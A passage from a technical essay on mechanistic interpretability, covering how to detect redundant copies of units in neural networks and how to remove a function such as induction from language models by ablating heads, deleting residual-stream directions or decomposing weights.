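Engineers use a similar procedure to shrink networks. *Neuron Merging* (2020) uses a scaling matrix to pass the contributions of removed units to the next layer. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) merges two units if the correlation between their activations is above a threshold and they switch on and off on nearly the same inputs. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (Kuniya and Ohkubo, 2026) replaces each cluster of units with one representative, which takes the sum of the cluster's outgoing weights. This works well if the units in a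 cluster respond alike. In networks that recognise handwritten digits, merging preserved accuracy better than deleting units.

Kuniya and Ohkubo also fit new incoming weights for the representative. This makes sense for compression but is too lenient as a test for copies, because the new unit may compute something that no original unit did. The test should use an existing unit unchanged.

The table shows the ideal results in the quadratic model.

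| Block | Causal rank | Units kept | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: four operators, 25 copies of each | 4 | 4 of 100 | 100% |
| C: weak traces of one shared signal | 1 | 1 of 100 | 25% |
| Ten units that build *x*² | 1 | 1 of 10 | 37% |
| 100 uncorrelated units, rotated or not | 95 | 95 of 100 | 95% |

The last block reaches 95 percent only because the test keeps nearly all of it. A high restored fraction is evidence for copies only when it comes from a small share of the units. The test is also stricter than requiring a match of 0.9, because restoring 95 percent of an operator requires a correlation of about 0.975.

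A test for copies must restore each missing unit from only one representative. Suppose that four units have the activations *p*, *q*, (*p* + *q*)/√2 and (*p* − *q*)/√2, where *p* and *q* are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that their write vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The rank is 2, and no unit is a copy of another. Any two units can still restore everything if the researcher chooses the best-fitting write vectors for them, because *p* and *q* can both be recovered from any two of the units. With only one representative per missing unit, the restored fraction is 75 percent.

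### Narrow text, noise and other layers

Narrow text can lower the rank, as with operators that only computer code triggers, and it can also raise the match. If *x* is never negative in the test text, the mirror images in the *x*² block never activate. The unit with *t* = 0.3 then correlates at 0.99 with *x*² and passes the replacement test. Repeating both measurements on a different kind of text reveals the error, because either the rank rises or the representatives that worked on the first text fail on the second.

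Noise has the opposite effect on rank. Suppose that 100 units carry the same signal, each with some independent noise, so that any two correlate at 0.9, and that their write vectors are perpendicular. In the quadratic model, one direction repairs 90 percent of the damage. The noise is spread equally over the other directions, so reaching 95 percent takes 50 directions in total. A causal rank of 50 suggests many operators, but the curve makes one large jump followed by a long, even climb. That shape and the high correlations between units both indicate noisy copies of one signal.

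In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) found that image classifiers contained groups of units that were noisy copies of one another. They kept a random subset of *w* units in the last hidden layer and set the rest to zero, without retraining. Once *w* was large enough, the excess error shrank in proportion to 1/√*w*, as the error of an average does with more independent measurements. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) therefore describes such a layer as a collection of independent estimates of a limited set of features.

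The smallest subset that still classified the training images almost perfectly had about 50, 100 or 200 units, depending on the task, while the layer's activations varied along only 2, 12 or 14 dimensions respectively. Each such copy has many more units than dimensions, and each unit may do only part of the computation, so comparing single units could miss the duplication entirely.

Doimo and colleagues also provide a way to recognise noise: they predicted the whole layer from a subset of its units with a linear map and checked whether the errors were correlated. The errors for different units were correlated when the subset was too small, because it lacked features that those units shared, but were small and nearly uncorrelated once the subset was large enough. The copies appeared only in wide networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, until the networks made no errors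 on the training images. Language models rarely fit their training text that closely, so they may not form such copies.

A sweep on one layer also misses copies in other layers. If layers 3 and 5 each have one unit for an operator, each layer appears to have a single-purpose unit. Searching all layers for the best match would find the second unit, but that unit may only be relaying the first one's output. The researcher can test this by removing the first unit and checking whether the second still carries the signal. If it does, the second unit computes the operator independently. If the signal appears in the second unit only after the removal, that unit is a backup.

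### Directions the network does not normally use

Some experiments change only one direction within a component's activations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a change can produce the expected behaviour by a route that the intact network does not use. Subspace patching is activation patching along a single unit vector *v*. If *h* is the activation on the current input and *h*′ the activation on the other input, the patched activation is

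*h* + (*h*′·*v* − *h*·*v*)*v*

Their toy network copies a number *x* to its output. It has three hidden units with the activations *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is twice the second activation plus the third. The first unit varies with *x* but has no effect on the output. The second would have an effect if it were not always zero, so the third alone determines the output. The table shows the results of patching values from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1.

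| Patch | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| First and second units, replaced whole | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching the third unit. It uses the variation in the first unit to push the second away from zero, which never happens in the intact network.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. They trained a direction in the activations of one feed-forward layer so that patching along it would make the model choose the other name. This patch removed 46.7 percent of the correct name's margin. Replacing the layer's entire activation should remove at least as much if the layer carries the information, but it increased the margin by 8 percent. The layer has 3,072 units but writes to a 768-dimensional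 stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on its output. When they deleted the part of the direction in those dimensions, the patch removed only 13.5 percent of the margin. They could even find an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the correct direction in the toy network fails the same check. Deleting the ineffective part of the third unit's direction leaves only 20 percent of the patch's effect, so the output becomes 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that the patch in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues address a similar concern in their own paper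 by arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that shifts nearly half the margin matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

The toy calculation shows that deleting the ineffective part is an unreliable check. Replacing the whole component is better, since it correctly accepts the third unit and rejects the first two. But it is not conclusive, because a component could contain two real signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues doubt that this is common, and they concede that rotating the toy network's hidden layer would make the suspicious direction look like the natural one. They argue that the boundaries between heads and feed-forward layers in a real network are meaningful, which limits the rotations worth considering.

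A rank sweep avoids part of this problem because it works on the block's contribution to the stream, which already excludes the ineffective activation directions. Directions from a singular value decomposition also stay within what the block writes, but a basis trained to restore the loss may include directions outside it. Suppose that a block writes (*s*, 0, *s*) and later layers read twice the second coordinate plus the third. A reconstruction along (1, 1, 0)/√2 writes (*s*/2, *s*/2, 0), which later layers also read as *s*, even though the block never writes to the second coordinate. The rank of 1 is still correct, since one number per token was enough, but the direction is wrong. Restricting the basis to directions along which the block's contribution varies prevents this, but in a real model the contribution varies a little along nearly every direction, so the researcher has to set a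 cutoff.

### Many explanations for the same network

The dispute over the toy network raises the more general problem that several incompatible explanations may pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

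They first listed the possible subnetworks and ran each one alone. Of these, 85 reproduced XOR perfectly. For each of the 85, they found an average of 535.8 ways to read every unit as a logic gate consistent with its activations. They also started from two different logical formulas for XOR and searched for groups of units that behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 ways to assign groups of units to these steps that passed every intervention, including some for each formula.

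Increasing the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of subnetwork readings from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid subnetworks in its last few layers alone.

An explanation of an XOR network has to fit only four possible inputs, whereas the text a language model processes would rule out far more explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might be smaller in large models but argue that somebody has to demonstrate this. They also suggest that multiple explanations may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control a network rather than to learn how it works.

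A restored fraction or a correlation between two units is a measurement, so it doesn't depend on which algorithm someone attributes to the network. Such measurements are enough to support the claim that certain units are copies on a given text. The claim that an operator is distributed also requires a list of operators, and several lists may fit equally well, as they do for the rotated block. Researchers who report a distributed code should therefore name the signals they mean and explain how they chose them.

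## Removing a function instead of a component

Once researchers have named a signal, they can try to remove it from the whole network, whichever components compute or carry it. They can remove all of those components, delete the residual stream directions that carry the signal, or split the network's weights into parts by function and remove the relevant parts.

### Removing every component that takes part

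Induction, which means copying whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, is a convenient test case because it is easy to measure. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Zhe Wang measured it with prompts made of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Only copying can predict a random token, so

induction gain = average loss on the first 128 tokens − average loss on the repeat

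GPT-2 small has a loss of 12.61 nats on the first copy and 0.21 on the repeat, a gain of 12.40. An ablation destroys the whole gain if the repeat becomes as hard to predict as the first copy.

Wang first grouped the heads using only the model's weights. For every pair of heads in different layers, Wang compared the directions the earlier head writes with those the later head reads, and linked the pairs that matched unusually well. A standard grouping algorithm then sorted most of the model's 144 heads into five communities. Wang chose to remove a community of 30 heads, which included the five that behave most like induction heads. It also included a previous-token head, which marks each position with the token before it so that induction heads can find what to copy.

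In this experiment, freezing a head means replacing its output at every position with its mean output. The table compares five sets of heads in GPT-2 small with random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer.

| Heads frozen | Gain destroyed | Random sets (median) | Added loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| Previous-token head | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
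| Other 24 heads | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
| Previous-token head and other 24 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| All 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |

Freezing the previous-token head and the other 24 together did nearly five times as much damage as the sum of the damage from freezing the head alone and the 24 alone. Wang interprets this kind of excess as redundancy. Some of the excess here may come from the measure, because the intact model assigns nearly all the probability to each repeated token, and its margin can shrink a lot before the loss rises noticeably. The result also does not show whether these heads share the work in the intact network or take over only after a removal. Conditional co-ablation could help distinguish these cases.

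Dividing the community differently gives the opposite pattern. Ablating the five induction heads destroys 60.8 percent of the gain, and ablating the other 25 heads destroys 72.9 percent. These losses add up to 133.7 percent, far more than the 94.7 percent lost when all 30 are ablated. The two groups work in sequence, so ablating either one stops most of the copying, and their separate losses overlap. Whether the separate losses add up to more or less than the loss from ablating the whole set therefore depends on how the researcher divides it.

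Wang repeated the experiment on five other models. The last column gives the median for random sets of the same size drawn from outside the community.

| Model | Heads in the community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
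| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

A figure above 100 percent means that the repeat became harder to predict than the first copy. The evidence is clearest in the two smaller GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 medium, freezing the five best-known induction heads had almost no effect on copying, but freezing their community stopped nearly all of it.

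The controls are less convincing in other models. In GPT-Neo, random sets matched by layer destroyed 97.1 percent of the gain, so Wang does not count that model as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains more than half the heads in 17 layers, so a set matched by layer has to include 222 of the community's own heads. That set destroyed 90.5 percent of the gain. In GPT-2 large, the community is a quarter of the model's heads, and freezing it added 4.8 nats to the loss on ordinary text, so the freeze removed far more than induction.

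Many feed-forward units also support induction, but each contributes very little. Wang ranked the units of GPT-2 small by how closely their write vectors match what the induction heads read. Replacing the top 100 with their means destroyed less than 1 percent of the gain. Replacing the top 1,000, or 2.7 percent of all units, destroyed 19.5 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for random units. Removing every unit that supports induction would therefore mean removing a great many units.

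### Deleting directions from the residual stream

If the participants all write along a few directions, a researcher can delete those directions without listing the participants. To delete a direction *v* of length 1, replace the stream *x* with

*x* − (*x*·*v*)*v*

at the input to every layer and before the final prediction. Repeating the deletion matters because later layers may write along *v* again.

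Projecting out a direction differs from deleting a component's term, which is the vector the component adds. Khemais points out that the projection also removes whatever the surviving components write along that direction. Suppose one component writes 2 × (1, 0) and another writes 5 × (0.6, 0.8).

| Edit | From the first component | From the second component | Stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 0 | 3, 4 | 5, 4 |
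| Delete the first component's term | 0, 0 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Project out (1, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |

The two edits are guaranteed to have the same effect only if the outputs of the surviving components are orthogonal to the deleted direction. Here, deleting the direction also removes part of the second component's output, which is a side effect if that component serves an unrelated function.

If the second component is a copy of the first, the projection instead removes too little. The remaining vector (0, 4) still varies with the same signal, so a later layer can still read that signal. Projection removes an operator cleanly only if all the copies write along the deleted directions and nothing else does. A researcher can also edit a single head without changing the others. Khemais shows that projecting a direction out of the inputs to a head's output matrix deletes exactly one term from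 what that head writes, although later components may still respond to the change.

#### Two directions that induction depends on

Wang searched for directions that the whole network uses for induction, in three steps:

1. Measure how strongly every head's weight matrices, and the matrices that connect the stream to the vocabulary and to token positions, read or write along each direction. Give every matrix an equal vote.
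2. Take the ten perpendicular directions with the highest totals.
3. Keep the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about tokens, since induction depends on position.

The Pythia models have no separate matrix for positions, so Wang estimated their position information from activations on random tokens. The table gives the share of the induction gain that each deletion destroyed, and then the nats it added to the loss on ordinary text. The outlier coordinates are the two entries of the stream with the largest typical values.

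| Model | Wang's two directions | Two directions of highest variance | Two outlier coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3%, +1.6 | 87.4%, +7.0 | 57.5%, +4.2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5%, +3.4 | 88.5%, +7.7 | 71.2%, +5.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8%, +1.3 | 86.6%, +3.4 | −19.0%, +1.8 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8%, +8.1 | 42.0%, +3.8 | 35.4%, +2.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, +9.7 | 78.0%, +7.2 | 83.5%, +6.9 |
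| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, +8.6 | 84.5%, +8.2 | 36.5%, +8.4 |

Deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3 percent of the gain and added at most 0.2 nats. Wang left out GPT-Neo because random deletions alone destroyed 60 to 98 percent of its gain.

#### One function or many

Removing the function also makes the models much worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the Pythia models. Pythia-2.8B's loss rises by 9.7 nats. Guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so the altered model does worse than guessing unless its original loss was below about 1.1 nats. A model that can no longer predict anything also has no induction gain, so the gain alone cannot show whether the model has lost only its ability to copy or its ability to predict text in general.

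Wang checked the loss on the first copy separately. It changed by at most 1.1 nats in the GPT-2 models, while the loss on the repeat rose nearly to the level of the first copy. The rise confirms that copying stopped. The first-copy loss is weak evidence about other abilities, because the first copy consists of 128 random tokens, which no model could predict.

Comparing deletions that do similar damage to ordinary text is more informative. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting Wang's directions destroyed 89.5 percent of the gain, while deleting the outlier coordinates harmed ordinary text about equally but destroyed only 36.5 percent. In GPT-2 large, deleting the outlier coordinates damaged ordinary text slightly more than deleting Wang's directions did, yet it increased the gain. Wang's directions therefore matter to induction in particular.

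The two directions also matter to other functions. Freezing the 30-head community in GPT-2 small destroyed slightly more of the gain than deleting the directions did, but it raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.51 nats, compared with 1.6 for the deletion. Losing induction should raise that loss by no more than about half a nat, so at least two thirds of the damage from the deletion probably has another source. Most likely, the directions carry information about position, which induction needs and many other computations also use.

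### Splitting the weights into parts by function

A third approach divides the weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, called parts here. Each part reads one direction and writes one direction, as in a singular value decomposition, but the parts do not have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the rank of the matrix.

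A single part can feed many units or heads, so its boundaries need not follow the architecture. The method chooses the parts by what the network can do without. On each input, a part has a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0, removing the part, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged. If *g* is 1, the part has to stay at full strength. Training repeats four steps:

1. Small auxiliary networks predict *g* for every part on the current input.
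2. The procedure multiplies each part by a random number between its *g* and 1.
3. It compares the output with the original network's, then adjusts the parts and the predictions to reduce the difference.
4. It penalises high values of *g*, so that as few parts as possible count as important.

Another term in the loss keeps the sum of the parts close to the original weights.

The researchers tested the method on small networks with known functions. One network had 50 units and had to apply *x* + max(0, *x*) to each of 100 inputs. It had fewer units than functions, so it spread each function over several units. The method split the matrix feeding the units into 100 parts, one for each function. The method also worked when the researchers spread the units over two or three layers. However, each part belongs to only one matrix, so someone has to group the parts from different layers. In these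 networks, the researchers already knew the right groups.

#### What the method does with copies and backups

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a language model and made the test stricter. Training now includes combinations of removals that an optimiser selects to do the most harm, as well as random ones. Ideally, keeping all the important parts should be enough to reproduce the output, whatever happens to the others.

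The next table applies this rule to two parts, A and B, on one input.

| Relation between A and B | Remove A only | Remove B only | Remove both | Which parts count as important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither matters | Same output | Same | Same | Neither |
| Either one is enough | Same | Same | Changed | One of them |
| Each supplies half of a signal | Changed | Changed | Changed | Both |
| They cancel each other | Changed | Changed | Same | Both |

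Removing parts one at a time would miss both parts in the second row, and removing all the supposedly unimportant parts together would miss both in the last row. Requiring every combination of removals to work catches both cases.

In the third row, the penalty on importance favours merging A and B into one part where that is possible. The eight copies in the clause-opening example all write the same signal, so one part of the output matrix can read all eight activations and write *v*. The same is true of the eight-unit distributed code, because its units also write along a single vector. Removing that part removes the operator in either arrangement, so even when a part is the right thing to remove, removing it may not show whether the units are copies.

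Backups fall in the second row. The rule lists either the usual component or its backup, and the penalty discourages listing both. The rule guarantees that the listed parts are enough to produce the output, but a backup may still produce it even after someone deletes them all. Anyone who deletes them therefore needs to test the function again.

#### Results in a small language model

The language model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition had 38,912 parts available and used 9,972, of which an average of 205 were important at a given token position. Halving, doubling or quadrupling the number of available parts hardly changed the number used.

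The number of parts in use is not comparable to a causal rank. The first layer has 3,709 parts in use, more than any other layer, whereas Oskin found that the intersection units of one model's first layer needed only four directions. The models differ, and so do the measures, because a part that matters on one token in ten thousand counts fully toward the number of parts in use but hardly affects the average loss in a rank sweep.

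An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions to determine how much to attend to each. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that removing a single query part in the second layer sharply reduced attention to recent tokens across several heads, while removing any other query part changed little. The heads are probably not copies, because they mostly read and write different directions, with an overlap close to chance. They seem to share a rule for which positions to attend to but move different information.

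Removing that query part also affects attention to earlier punctuation and line breaks, which it directs when combined with a different key part. Removing only the recent-token behaviour would require deleting the interaction between one query part and one key part.

The paper also shows how much a small sufficient set can leave out. After *The princess lost*, the model gives *her* a probability of 0.586. Keeping only six parts raised this to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 when an optimiser chose how much of each remaining part to restore. A set of 150 parts was much more robust, though the worst combination of restored parts still lowered the probability to 0.443. The six parts are enough to promote *her*, but they do not suppress the other parts of the network that promote different words. The same weakness may affect any small set found by setting everything else to zero, including the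 eight-component sets in Oskin's experiments.

In another example, the model has to close an angle bracket after *< u , v*. It gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.547. Removing one part lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), behaves much like the margin between logits. It fell by 1.86 and 1.32 in the single removals and by 3.22 in the joint one, which is almost exactly their sum, so neither part appears to be a backup for the other. After the joint removal, the model shifted probability to other kinds of closing symbol, so it still predicted that a bracket should close but could no longer identify which kind.

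The decomposition does not fully meet its own standard. The intact model has a loss of 2.71 nats, which rises to 2.84 under random removals of unimportant parts and to 3.02 when only parts with an importance above one half remain. When an optimiser searched for harmful combinations of removals, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. Some supposedly unimportant parts are therefore essential in combination.

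The researchers think the decomposition could be made more robust, but they do not want complete robustness. An optimiser can exploit random interference from parts the network does not use, so requiring a perfect score might rule out a correct decomposition. They are unsure how much robustness is enough. They also lack a general measure of how simple a part is. Their way of grouping parts misses functions whose parts act at different token positions, which may include induction.

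### Prior knowledge and side effects

| What to remove | What the researcher needs to know first | What else goes |
|---|---|---|
| Every component involved | Which components take part, including backups | Everything else those components do |
| Directions in the stream | Which directions carry the signal | Everything any component writes along them |
| Parts of the weights | Which parts of a trained decomposition serve the function | Any other function that uses the same parts |

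All three methods also require a test of the function and some knowledge of it to choose what to remove. Wang derived the communities from the weights but picked one because it contained known induction heads. Wang also used the knowledge that induction depends on position to choose the two directions. When Wang ignored position and chose the two directions with the highest totals in Pythia-160m, deleting them destroyed only 46 percent of the gain instead of 95.8 percent. Parameter decomposition does not start from a chosen function, but it requires a long training run, and someone then has to work out what the parts do.

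The side effects of head removal and direction deletion vary between models. Freezing the community was the more selective method in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 large, freezing the community added 4.8 nats to the loss on ordinary text. Deleting two directions added 1.3 nats and left about a fifth of the induction gain.

For parameter decomposition, the best evidence on side effects comes from an edit instead of a removal. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* changed the write direction of one part so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, and compared this edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small correction to the weights. On text unrelated to emoticons, the manual edit disturbed the predictions less than a LoRA correction trained on 10 examples but more than one trained on 947 examples. The paper acknowledges picking a favourable case, since the model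 had several parts devoted almost entirely to emoticons.

Oskin's correlation penalty addresses side effects during training, by producing a network in which an edit needs to change fewer units. For networks that are already trained, a fair comparison would use each of the three methods to remove induction from the same model until the same small gain remained, then measure the loss on ordinary text and test several unrelated abilities.
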